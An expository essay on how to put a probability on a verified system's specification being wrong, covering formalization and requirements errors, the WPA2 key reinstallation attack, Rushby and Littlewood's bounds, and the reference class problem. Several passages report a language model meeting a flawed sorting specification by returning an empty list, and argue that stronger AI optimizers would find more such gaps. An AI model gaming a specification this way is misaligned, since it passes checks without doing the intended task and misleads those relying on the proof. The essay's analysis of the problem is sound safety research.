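# Estimating the Probability That a Verified System's Specification Is Wrong: Reference Classes and Unconceived Hazards

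## What is a specification error, and what would its probability mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, chip or communication protocol meets its formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the system must do or must never do. Engineers use it where failures can kill people or cost a great deal of money, for instance in aircraft controls, reactor protection systems and space probes. A successful proof shows that the system meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. A specification error is a mismatch between the formal specification and what the system has to do to be safe or useful.

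Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants set many of their targets as probabilities, so anyone who bases a safety claim on a proof eventually has to put a number on the doubt about the specification. Such numbers normally come from the record of similar systems, but people can reasonably disagree about which systems are similar. Some specifications are also wrong because of dangers nobody had thought of, and it is unclear whether a probability can cover those at all. Both difficulties depend on what exactly can go wrong with a specification and what the number would be a probability of.

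### What a proof covers

*claimcheck* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing specifications with the plain-language requirements behind them, gives the example of a routine meant to sort a list of numbers. The specification requires that no number in the output be larger than any number after it. A verifier, which is a program that checks proofs mechanically, confirms that the code meets this condition on every possible input. But it would also accept a proof for a routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The specification lacks a second clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input.

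Logicians write what a verifier establishes as {P} C {Q}, which means that if the input satisfies condition P and the code C finishes running, the output satisfies condition Q. *VerusEval* (2026), a study of machine-written specifications for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, requires P and Q to accept every correct pair of input and output and to reject every incorrect pair. The sorting specification meets the first requirement but not the second. The same is true of one specification in the study, which required the returned list to have the minimum length but did not require it to belong to the set S.

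A gap in a specification can be harder to see than a missing clause. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which a language model writes code together with its proof, includes a specification for a routine that should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A language model submitted the empty list, which meets this condition because both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number. The specification's author had thought of the requirement that each number occur only once, but had put it inside the condition for being in the output instead of stating it separately.

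Reviewers can easily miss such a slip. *claimcheck* reports that reading "sort a list" first makes a model more likely to agree that the specification describes sorting. The tool therefore has one model translate the specification into English without access to the original requirement. Human reviewers presumably have the same bias.

### Four places for an error to sit

The sorting examples are formalization errors, in which people knew what they wanted but wrote a formal specification that meant something else. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, mentions another from an experiment called Darts, where careful review missed a reversed sign in one equation of a formal specification and the error reached the test phase.

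In a requirements error, the formal text matches what people wanted, but they wanted the wrong thing or left something out. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an in-flight emergency that shows how software can meet its requirements while the aircraft gets into trouble. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one issued the commands. Both had known faults, and the one ranked healthier could not drive the data bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both pumping computers had failed,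 probably to avoid false alarms.

Two other sources of failure lie outside the specification. Verified code usually depends on hardware and on code that nobody has verified, such as libraries, a compiler or an operating system. The proof tool may also have a bug that makes it accept a false theorem. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) ranks tool bugs as far rarer than the other problems, although non-specialists tend to worry about them most.

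Some errors fit more than one of these categories. Computer Things gives the example of binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. People had informally proved it correct for integers of unlimited size, but in many programming languages integers overflow when a sum gets too large. This error could be classified as a wrong property or as a wrong assumption about the machine. Leftpad, a small routine that pads text to a given width, raises a similar problem. The proofs show that the result has the right number of characters, for some definition of "character", but a user may want text that lines up on the screen. If the text contains a Hebrew letter with several accent marks, the right number of characters doesn't guarantee that it lines up. Whoever specified only the number of characters may have misjudged what users need, or may have known but found alignment too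 hard to express. Counts of errors by kind therefore depend on how such cases are classified.

Not every specification error is dangerous. Zhao considers a program that must compute the sine of x, for x between 0 and 2, to within 5%, and must never return a value above 1. A specification that allows only a 1% error will reject a good program with a 3% error, which is a nuisance. A specification that omits the limit of 1 does no harm if the program never exceeds 1 anyway. The omission is dangerous when the program also lacks the limit, because a faulty program then passes verification. Zhao calls this a common cause fault and attributes it to causes such as a poor understanding of the problem or ambiguous project documents.

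### How an unconceived hazard becomes a requirements error

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, and a safety analysis starts by listing the hazards people can think of. The 2017 attack on WPA2, then the security standard for modern Wi-Fi networks, shows what can happen when the list omits a hazard.

When a phone or laptop joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. This exchange is called the "four-way handshake". The device installs the key after the third message and confirms with the fourth. From then on it scrambles each packet of data with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and a packet number that goes up by one each time. The keystream must not repeat, because someone who knows the contents of one packet can work out its keystream and read every other packet that used it.

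The security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a device repeat packet numbers under the same key. An attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point resends the third. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet number. This can happen even without an attacker, if the fourth message is lost to radio noise.

The attack was surprising because both parts of the system had security proofs. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists one proof that the negotiated key is secret and another that the encryption protocol is secure. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, adds the conditions under which they hold. A 2005 analysis by He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell showed that the handshake yields a secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. The encryption proof holds provided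 that packet numbers never repeat under the same key. The attack contradicts neither proof. The key stays secret, and the attacker cannot impersonate either party during the handshake. But the formal model of the handshake did not specify when or how often a device should install the key, so the handshake proof did not guarantee the condition that the encryption proof relied on.

This was a requirements error. The people who formalized the handshake wanted a secret key and confirmed identities, and their specification expressed both. They left out a condition such as "a device installs a given key only once", apparently because the danger had not occurred to them, so nobody had to prove that the handshake met it.

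The hazard may not have been so hard to foresee. *Falling through the KRACKs* puts part of the blame on a standards body whose documents were hard to get and which never formally described the handshake's states, and notes that "apparently nobody looked closely" at the two components joined together. Cryptographers knew that a repeated packet number is fatal, since their proofs require that packet numbers never repeat. They had missed that resending the third message could cause a repeat. So whether a hazard counts as unconceived depends partly on how specifically one describes it.

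The repair was also incomplete. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the standard's official countermeasure for the group key, which protects broadcast traffic. They let the victim install a newer key, then used messages from a power-saving feature to make it reinstall an older one.

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) distinguishes events unknown to everyone, events unknown to the analysts but known to others, and events the analysts knew about but judged too improbable to matter. An unconceived hazard is one that nobody involved in the analysis has thought of, so the term covers the first two kinds. The analysts considered the third kind but gave it too low a probability, which better estimation can correct. Wider consultation can uncover hazards that outsiders already know about, but neither method helps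 much with hazards nobody has thought of.

Aven calls all three "black swans". Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would reserve that name for events unknown to everyone, and argue from cases that the wider usage leads to bad risk management. Their restriction seems sensible here too, since the wider usage would let a company that had underrated a known hazard call it unforeseeable. It is harder to say whether the catch-all hypothesis, that the cause of failure is not on any list drawn up so far, can have a probability.

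### Two readings of one probability

Putting a probability on these doubts requires defining an event. In 2000 the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood proposed using the event that the program is imperfect. A program is perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, distinguishes perfection from correctness, which is relative to the stated requirements. Judging a program perfect also means judging that those requirements are right. The probability of imperfection therefore includes the chance of failures from wrong requirements, along with all other failures.

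Zhao points out that "probability of non-perfection" has been used for two different quantities. The first is the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same problem, with each program weighted by its chance of being produced. On this reading, the probability is a fact about the process and the problem. Nobody knows its value, but an assessor can have beliefs about it, and might for instance be 90% confident that it is below 10⁻⁴.

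The other quantity concerns the single program at hand, which is either perfect or not, so the probability is an assessor's degree of belief that the program is imperfect. Zhao argues that it makes no sense to ask how confident the assessor is in that number, because the number is already a measure of the assessor's confidence.

Whether the probability is a population share or a degree of belief affects what counts as evidence for it. An assessor could in principle estimate a population share from a record of similar projects, though nobody has assembled the relevant population. A degree of belief can draw on anything the assessor knows about this particular program, such as who checked its specification, but two competent assessors may reach different numbers. If the population consists of imagined programs that all share one formal specification, a single error in it can make many of them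 defective at once, and the share is then weak evidence of how often specifications are wrong. The imagined process therefore has to write a new specification, as well as a new program, each time.

### From imperfection to failure

Suppose the system has to act on certain occasions, called demands, as when a reactor needs shutting down. Rushby splits the probability that the software fails on a randomly chosen demand into two cases:

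P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first product is zero, because perfect software does not fail. In the second, P(fails | imperfect) is at most 1. Hence

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

The bound is crude, since many faults cause trouble only on rare inputs, but it connects a proof, which is evidence about perfection, to the failure probabilities that regulators ask for. Testing cannot demonstrate the strictest of these. Rushby puts the practical limit of statistical testing at about 10⁻⁴, while the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The aircraft target assumes that a fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10⁷ hours in its lifetime and has a hundred potential catastrophic failures, none of which should be expected to happen in that time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing for such a rate could take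 114,000 years.

A claim of perfection also holds for any length of service. In Zhao's example, 99% confidence that a system will survive 100 demands requires a failure probability of no more than about 10⁻⁴ per demand, and for 10,000 demands the limit falls to about 10⁻⁶. Someone who is 99% confident that the system is perfect has the same confidence that it will survive any number of demands.

A probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴ is still far larger than 10⁻⁹, but it becomes more useful in a system with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with a software-based protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software-based system was free of faults, but the claim was at least conceivable for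 the hard-wired one.

Experiments and theory both show that two ordinary channels, each failing once in a thousand demands, cannot be assumed to fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of channel A suggests that the demand is hard and that B is more likely to fail too. The correct expression adds a term to the product of the two failure rates for how far the same demands are difficult for both channels, and that term is itself hard to estimate.

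Imperfection escapes this problem because it is a property of the whole program and is the same on every demand. Let channel A fail on a random demand with probability p_A, and let the simple channel B be imperfect with probability p_B. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then the system's probability of failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Once p_A and p_B are given, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this demand, so

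P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Littlewood and Rushby explain why "has a valid proof" could not replace "is perfect" in this argument. A proof is relative to a specification, so a channel with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is flawed.

Of course nobody knows p_A and p_B, and an assessor's beliefs about the two may be connected. If channel A fails in testing, the assessor may begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and that is bad news for channel B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by reserving a probability C for faults common to both channels and assuming certain failure in that case:

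P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessor's own probabilities, excluding common faults. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If P_A and P_B both fall to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound falls only to about 10⁻⁵ because C has not changed.

This limitation is serious for specification errors. Both channels must meet the same top-level safety requirements, so a hazard missing from the analysis behind those requirements belongs in C, and multiplication does not reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby took the value 10⁻⁵ from the British practice of refusing to accept claims below a certain limit, not from a measured frequency. They thought 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for common faults alone, but chose the larger figure to also cover any connection between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels.

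Littlewood and Povyakalo give a method that doesn't assume beliefs about p_A and p_B are independent. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method multiplies the two bounds to get 10⁻⁸ and adds the two doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 15%.

### Rushby's figures

Rushby's 2009 paper goes through the ways a verification can mislead and suggests what probability an assessor might assign to each. It starts with wrong requirements, which Rushby calls the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems but then sets aside. He argues that the software most likely to be formally verified is small and has a backup or monitoring role, with requirements taken straight from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe enough for its use. An error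 there would undermine the certification of the entire system, so he considers it outside the scope of formal verification. This is a fair way to divide the work between specialists, but his definition of perfection includes having the right requirements, so his figures cannot add up to the full probability of non-perfection.

He also removes inconsistency from the calculation. A specification that contradicts itself allows a proof of anything, but engineers can rule this out by exhibiting a model that satisfies all its statements. The remaining concerns, from most to least serious, are wrong formalization, incompleteness and unsound tools. Incompleteness includes aspects that none of the analysis tools covers and, most importantly, the gap between the most detailed verified design and the code that runs.

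Rushby thinks an assessor could defend a probability of about 10⁻⁴ for wrong formalization, provided that people have challenged the specification thoroughly, for example by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, checking that things that ought to fail do fail, and running it where it is executable. He suggests a similar figure for incompleteness, based on testing and other scrutiny. He suggests 10⁻⁵ or less for the proof tools if a small trusted core or an independent checker backs them up, and says he knew of no false result from a major verification system that had escaped into wider use. The three probabilities add up to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴.

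I would not put much weight on the exact values.

Rushby based the ranking on his personal experience. The numbers are degrees of belief that he considers attainable, and he did not derive them from a count of past specifications. Three years later, he and Littlewood gave a range of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ for the probability that a verified channel is imperfect. They used 10⁻² in their worked example because nobody yet had experience assessing such probabilities.

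Zhao raises a more basic objection, that people cannot express doubts as small as 10⁻⁵ about a single thing. With doubts of an ordinary size, the results are much weaker. An assessor who is 95% confident that channel A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 99% confident that channel B is perfect, can conclude only that the pair fails on at most about 1% of demands. The bound improves to about 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is also certain that A fails less than once in a thousand demands. Data on how often formal specifications have turned out to be wrong would provide some check on Rushby's 10⁻⁴ for formalization, but he gave no figure for requirements errors.

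## Which past systems should a verified system be compared with?

To check Rushby's 10⁻⁴, an assessor would need a record of past specifications and would have to decide which of them resemble the new one. The assessor then uses the frequency of errors in that group, called the reference class, as the probability of an error in the new specification. Philosophers call this direct inference. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann 2017) gives the example of Roland, an Austrian man. If 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, the probability that Roland smokes is 27.3%. If he is also 32, and 35.7% of Austrian men of that age smoke, 35.7% is the better figure.

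Every person and every system belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome usually differs between them. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that John Smith is an Englishman but also a native of some part of England, and that the list of such details never ends. He ignored most of them because rare combinations leave too few cases to average. Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, turned this into a rule in 1949: the right class is "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, 2010).

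### A regulator with 200 records

Suppose a regulator has records of 200 verified systems, of which 30 turned out to have a specification error. (The numbers are invented.) The new system is a cryptographic library, and an independent team has reviewed its specification. The past errors fall as follows:

| | Independent review | No independent review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic | 0 of 3 | 12 of 37 | 12 of 40 (30%) |
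| Other | 2 of 47 | 16 of 113 | 18 of 160 (11%) |
| All | 2 of 50 (4%) | 28 of 150 (19%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The narrowest class that fits the new system contains three systems, none of which had a specification error. This does not show that the probability of an error is zero. If the true rate for such systems were 30%, all three would still be free of errors about a third of the time.

Under Reichenbach's rule, the regulator must therefore go back to a wider class, either the 40 cryptographic systems, which give 30%, or the 50 reviewed ones, which give 4%. Neither class contains the other, so neither counts as narrower under the rule, and the regulator can't use it to choose between them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard 95% confidence intervals, about 17% to 47% for the cryptographic systems and about 0.5% to 14% for the reviewed ones, don't overlap. Reichenbach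 thought the only remedy was to collect more data on systems that belong to both classes, which here means waiting for people to build and review more verified cryptographic systems.

The estimate also depends on how many systems a class must contain to count as "reliable". A regulator who requires at least 100 systems has to use the full class of 200 and gets an estimate of 15%.

People can also choose a reference class to support their side. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes how parties to a lawsuit each propose the class that suits them. A plaintiff who blames a chemical spill for her cancer wants a class with a low background risk, such as women under fifty with no family history, while the defendant points out that she smokes. The problem arises when plausible classes conflict, since a jury would reject a silly one. Here the developer would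 cite the 4% and a critic the 30%, and both would be quoting the record correctly.

### Hájek's argument that nobody escapes

It is tempting to blame the whole difficulty on the idea that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival interpretations of probability have the same problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

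1. Probability is supposed to guide belief and action. A probability of 4% should give the regulator a reason to worry less than a probability of 30% would.
2. An interpretation can explain this only if it restricts which numbers are acceptable, beyond requiring that they obey the mathematical rules of probability.
3. The restrictions that the main interpretations offer depend on how one classifies the case.
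4. So every interpretation that explains why probability should guide belief has a reference class problem. Those that avoid the problem leave the guidance unexplained, and Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories.

Most of Hájek's argument defends the third premise, one interpretation of probability at a time. On the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. A regulator who divides the cases into "error" and "no error" gets a probability of error of one half, while one who divides them into "no error", "formalization error", "requirements error" and "both" gets three quarters. On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, but this depends on the language used to describe the evidence.

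The propensity interpretation treats probability as a tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. In its long-run version the set-up must be repeatable, so someone has to decide what counts as repeating it. The population reading of non-perfection raises the same question. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on their two-channel method, explains the probability as the chance that software "of this size with this kind of functionality", developed by such-and-such methods, is imperfect. The class can be defined by size, functionality or method, and each can be specified broadly or narrowly. Another version of the theory gives each single event its own propensity, fixed by the entire state of the world. That removes the choice of class, but nobody could estimate such a propensity from a record of past outcomes.

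Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is whether there is a single probability that this specification is wrong. He thinks this problem disappears if we treat conditional probability as basic. The probability of an error is 30% given that a system is cryptographic and 4% given that it had a review, and these two statements don't contradict each other. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities the regulator should act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

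A subjectivist, for whom probability is a person's degree of belief, can reply that the regulator never has to choose a reference class. She should use everything she knows about the library, and her probability given all of that is a single number.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what the number should be. If her beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, then 0.1% and 60% are equally acceptable, and the developer has no reason to care which she holds. If they also have to match known frequencies, she needs to know which frequencies, and that is the reference class problem again. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) draws the same conclusion about medicine, that treating probabilities as credences leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain them. Subjectivists often answer that shared evidence brings people's beliefs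 together over time. That happens only if they already agree on which past cases are alike, and the developer and the critic disagree about that.

The subjectivist approach is still useful because it lets a regulator calculate a definite probability from a belief that she can state and others can challenge. For example, she might believe that independent review removes the same share of errors in cryptography as it does elsewhere.

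### Combining classes that conflict

One way to limit the choice is to count only relevant features. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed narrowing a class only by features that change the frequency of the outcome, which rules out features such as the colour of the developers' office. Franklin agrees and defines relevance as correlation, so a feature is relevant if knowing it gives some information about the outcome. The ideal class then consists of the cases that share all of the verified system's relevant features.

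Both features in the example are relevant, because cryptographic systems had errors more often than the others and reviewed systems had them less often. The ideal class is therefore still the class of three systems that have both features. When the ideal class is tiny or empty, Franklin says, how to combine the wider classes is "unsolved". He cites an old puzzle about whether a man who is both a Texan and a philosopher is a millionaire, given that 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are.

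Several philosophers have proposed rules for such cases. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng take the smallest interval that covers both frequencies, which here is 4% to 30%. This is honest about the conflict but may not help a regulator whose limit is 10%. An assessor who needs one number could add a rule of Jon Williamson's, which Wallmann describes, and take the value in the interval closest to 50%, as the most cautious. That gives 30%. (Williamson himself is no friend of the narrowest-class rule: in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (2022), he argues that it faces formidable problems.)

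Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, gets a single number by means of an ingenious construction. Imagine pairing every cryptographic system with every reviewed one, and keeping only the pairs in which both members have an error or both are sound. The new library, paired with itself, must belong to this set, because it cannot be both flawed and sound. The frequency of flawed pairs follows from the two known rates:

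(0.30 × 0.04) / (0.30 × 0.04 + 0.70 × 0.96) ≈ 1.8%

Thorn argues that the set of pairs is more specific than either original class, so anyone who prefers specific classes should use it.

The result is hard to accept because learning that the library is cryptographic lowered the estimate from 4% to 1.8%, even though cryptographic systems had errors twice as often as the average system. The formula treats any rate below 50% as evidence that a system is sound. That makes sense only if the normal rate is 50%, but in this record it is 15%.

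John Pollock's earlier rule includes the normal rate. Write v and w for the rates in the two classes and u for the rate in the population that contains both. As Thorn restates it, the rule estimates the rate in the overlap as

vw(1 − u) / (u(1 − v − w) + vw),

which gives 9.2% with u at 15%. Converting the rates to odds shows what the formula does. Being cryptographic multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.4, and having had a review divides them by about 4.2. The rule applies both factors to the overall odds.

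Thorn objects that Pollock takes u, the rate in the wider population, from the set of all objects, where most rates are close to zero or one. If 1% of all objects have some property and half of each of two classes has it, the rule puts the rate in their overlap at 99%. Using verified systems as the population avoids this absurd result. Thorn's other objection is harder to answer. Pollock's theory implies near-certainty that the rate in the overlap is close to the calculated value, but the rates in two classes barely limit the rate among members of both. For example, review might work perfectly on cryptographic specifications or not at all.

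### Narrow classes and thin data

All these rules assume that a narrower class is better when its frequency is known. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, notes that philosophers since Venn had mostly taken this for granted, and offers an argument for it. Suppose an assessor must give the same probability to all systems she cannot tell apart, and is penalized by the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 for none. For the 40 cryptographic systems, her average penalty is 0.2325 if she says 15% and 0.21 if she says 30%. No other probability gives a lower penalty than 30%. Thorn proves the same for every "proper" scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

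The proof has two limits that matter to the regulator. First, it concerns total accuracy over a whole class, and she has one library to judge. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes the related point that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Second, the proof requires the true frequency in a class that includes the new system, and the record covers only past members. A forecast of 0% has a perfect score on the three cryptographic systems reviewed so far, but would lose it if the fourth system's specification turned out to be wrong.

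Kyburg and Teng have a rule for choosing between a broad class with a precise frequency and a narrow class with a vague one. They use the broad class if its interval lies inside the narrow class's interval, and the narrow class if the two intervals conflict. Wallmann shows that under this rule a small change in the broad-class frequency can change the answer a lot. If the narrow-class interval is 20% to 60% and the broad-class frequency is 20%, the probability is 20%. If the broad-class frequency is 19% instead, the answer is the whole interval from 20% to 60%.

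He also repeats Stone's example of the rule leading to a bad bet. A company fills its urns with 51% red balls overall, but its Taiwan division uses somewhere between 1% and 52%. Asked to guess the colour of a ball from a Taiwanese urn, most people would sensibly say it isn't red. Someone following the rule would use the 51% figure and bet on red.

Thorn instead estimates the missing frequency by counting subsets. Suppose 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and the share in its ten-member command unit is known to be either 20% or 70%. Thorn weights each possibility by the number of ten-soldier subsets with that share. Wallmann calculates that 20% gets about 156 times the weight of 70%, so the expected share is 20.3%.

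Wallmann objects that people choose reference classes because they suspect a causal connection with the outcome, not at random, and that they are often right. The regulator's record fits this. The 40 cryptographic systems contained 12 of the 30 errors among the 200 systems. An assessor who treated "cryptographic" as a random label would have given that many errors or more only about a 0.5% chance.

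Wallmann's own proposal is to start from the spread of frequencies in the classes people actually use, then update on whatever data the narrow class provides. Suppose past experience makes rates of 4%, 15% and 30% equally likely for a class like "cryptographic and reviewed". The average is 16%. Observing three systems without an error favors the 4% rate and lowers the average to 12.5%. That seems about the right amount of influence for three observations. But the result still depends mostly on the starting spread, and Wallmann leaves how to measure that spread to further research.

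### Scoring the classifications

Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is like choosing a curve to fit a set of points, because a class that is too broad ignores real differences and one that is too narrow fits noise. His solution is to use a statistical formula that weighs fit against complexity. A court could use it to decide which party's class is better. A common choice is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), in which lower scores are better and each rate estimated from the data adds two points.

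For the 200 systems, the AIC is 171.1 when they are treated as one class, 165.4 when they are split by cryptography and 165.2 when they are split by review. Both splits score better than the single class, but their scores are too close to show whether 30% or 4% is the better estimate.

A third option is to split the record by both features at once, into the four cells of the table. This scores 163.3, the best so far. The regulator would then group the library with the three systems in its cell, none of which had errors, and estimate its risk at zero. But AIC measures how well a scheme fits all 200 systems, and 197 of them are in the other cells, so a scheme can score best because it fits cells that have nothing to do with the new system. The ranking also depends on the formula. The Bayesian information criterion, which is equally standard, adds a penalty of about 5.3 points per rate for a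 record of this size and ranks the four-cell scheme last.

Cheng writes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, and that a court doesn't need to, because it only has to decide which side's reference class is better. A regulator has a harder job, because she needs a number she can compare with a limit, and even the better class may be poor.

### Which features could cause an error?

None of the rules so far uses knowledge of how specifications go wrong. This knowledge matters most when the narrow class contains very few systems.

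The 4% error rate for reviewed systems and the 30% rate for cryptographic systems both come almost entirely from systems unlike the new library, which is both reviewed and cryptographic. Of the 50 reviewed systems, 47 are not cryptographic, and of the 40 cryptographic systems, 37 were not reviewed. The regulator needs to know whether review works as well on cryptographic specifications as on others. Outside cryptography, reviewed systems had errors about 30% as often as unreviewed ones. If the same ratio holds for cryptography, the library's risk is about 10%. If reviewers tend to miss the same cryptographic hazards as the people who wrote the specification, the risk could be close to 32%, the rate for unreviewed cryptographic systems.

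The answer probably depends on the method of review. Comparing formulas with their intended meaning can catch a formalization error, such as a clause in the wrong place. It would not have helped much with the Wi-Fi handshake, where the formal text matched what its authors meant. To find requirements errors, reviewers would have to ask what else could go wrong. "Independent review" in a database could mean either kind of review.

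Independent review may also have had no effect. Managers may have sent reviewers only small or well-funded projects, which would have had few errors anyway.

The domain could matter because cryptographic systems have adversaries, who look for whatever the specification leaves out. But those adversaries, and the researchers who find flaws before they do, also expose errors. A similar flaw in a warehouse system might never be recorded, so better detection in cryptography could explain some of the difference between 30% and 11%.

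If each clause of a specification had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a specification with 20 clauses would have a 2% chance of containing an error and one with 500 clauses a 39% chance. Counting errors per clause would then be more informative than counting them per system. But omissions don't follow this pattern, because leaving out a clause makes a specification shorter, as in the sorting specification that allowed an empty list.

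The team's experience seems relevant to both kinds of error, but a class of one team's projects will nearly always be small. It also matters who wrote the specification, especially whether the same person wrote the program, because one misunderstanding can then cause the kind of shared fault that Zhao describes. A language model can write thousands of specifications, enough for precise statistics, but their errors may share a cause, and the model's record loses much of its value when a new model replaces it.

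The best reference class for formalization errors may differ from the best one for requirements errors. A regulator could reasonably estimate the two separately, comparing systems by author and checking method for formalization errors, and by domain and the domain's novelty for requirements errors. This requires a record that distinguishes the two kinds of error. It also replaces one contestable choice with several smaller ones, but these at least concern causes that people can investigate.

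### The first system of its kind

Causal knowledge is hardest to apply to a system when no similar system exists. Some AI safety researchers hope to verify advanced AI systems against a mathematical model of the world. The model describes how the world responds to the system's actions, and a safety condition describes the outcomes to avoid. A proof then shows that, within the model, the system avoids those outcomes or keeps their probability below some limit. The model is part of the specification, so if it leaves out a process through which the system can do harm, the specification is wrong even though the proof is still valid.

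An assessor could compare a verified system with four classes of precedent, but no precedent belongs to all four. Verified software has formal specifications, but most of them describe a program's inputs and outputs, not its effects on people. Engineering models of aircraft and reactors describe physical effects, but only in surroundings that engineers have restricted and studied for decades. Economic and climate models cover something closer to the open world, but people seldom use them as premises in a proof, and their errors are matters of degree. Existing AI systems show what happens when a powerful optimizer pursues a badly stated goal, but they usually have no formal specification.

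If verified software is the narrowest class with reliable statistics, Reichenbach's rule assigns verified software's error rate to the AI system. This is a weakness, because the rule doesn't adjust for how little the two have in common. Kyburg and Teng's interval would cover the rates in several remote classes, but the true rate could lie outside it. Pollock's formula in effect assumes that each feature changes the odds by the same factor whatever the other features are. That is doubtful here, because a capable optimizer probably makes an omission more dangerous in an open world than in a closed one.

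Engineers are cautious even about inferring a component's reliability from its own operating history. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a component to count as "proven in use" on the basis of that history, but the chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach warns that the inference requires exactly the same software, used in exactly the same conditions. At many points in a program, a small change in input produces completely different behaviour, so even a slightly different use can make the history worthless. An AI system that acts in the open world would constantly meet new conditions.

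An assessor can still argue about whether specification errors would be more or less common in the system being assessed than in ordinary verified software. The language model that satisfied a flawed sorting specification with an empty list had found a gap its author did not intend. A system that searches more widely for ways to meet its specification should find more such gaps, and a model of the world has more room for them than a sorting routine. Both points suggest a higher rate of specification errors and a greater chance that any given error does harm. Heavier scrutiny would reduce errors, especially formalization errors. On balance, the record of ordinary software seems more defensible as a rough lower limit than as an estimate, but this is a judgment about causes that no frequency directly supports.

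Specification clauses about memory use or file access resemble clauses in earlier verified systems, so the error rates of those earlier clauses could carry over. No such record exists for the completeness of the world model, and one would accumulate slowly. If the first ten systems all relied on the same world model, they would provide ten observations of the software but only one of the model.

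## How often have formal specifications turned out to be wrong?

The real records are smaller and messier than the regulator's invented table of 200 systems. Most come from researchers who picked a verified system or a collection of formal statements and looked for mistakes. The verified systems are closer to what a regulator has to judge, but researchers have checked only a handful this way. The collections contain hundreds or thousands of statements, mostly theorems and specifications of small programs that nobody's safety depends on.

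### Verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each has to keep copies of data consistent across several machines when machines crash or messages go missing. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated packets and failed disk operations, and found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. None were in the verified protocols, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems of this kind.

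One debatable specification error concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and the server should carry it out only once. IronFleet's servers did so, but the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood it, the consistency property they set out to prove did not cover repeated requests.

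The other error was in a test program for Chapar. The program should have checked that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. It instead checked for the post, which it had already found, so the check could never fail. Neither error made the actual servers behave incorrectly.

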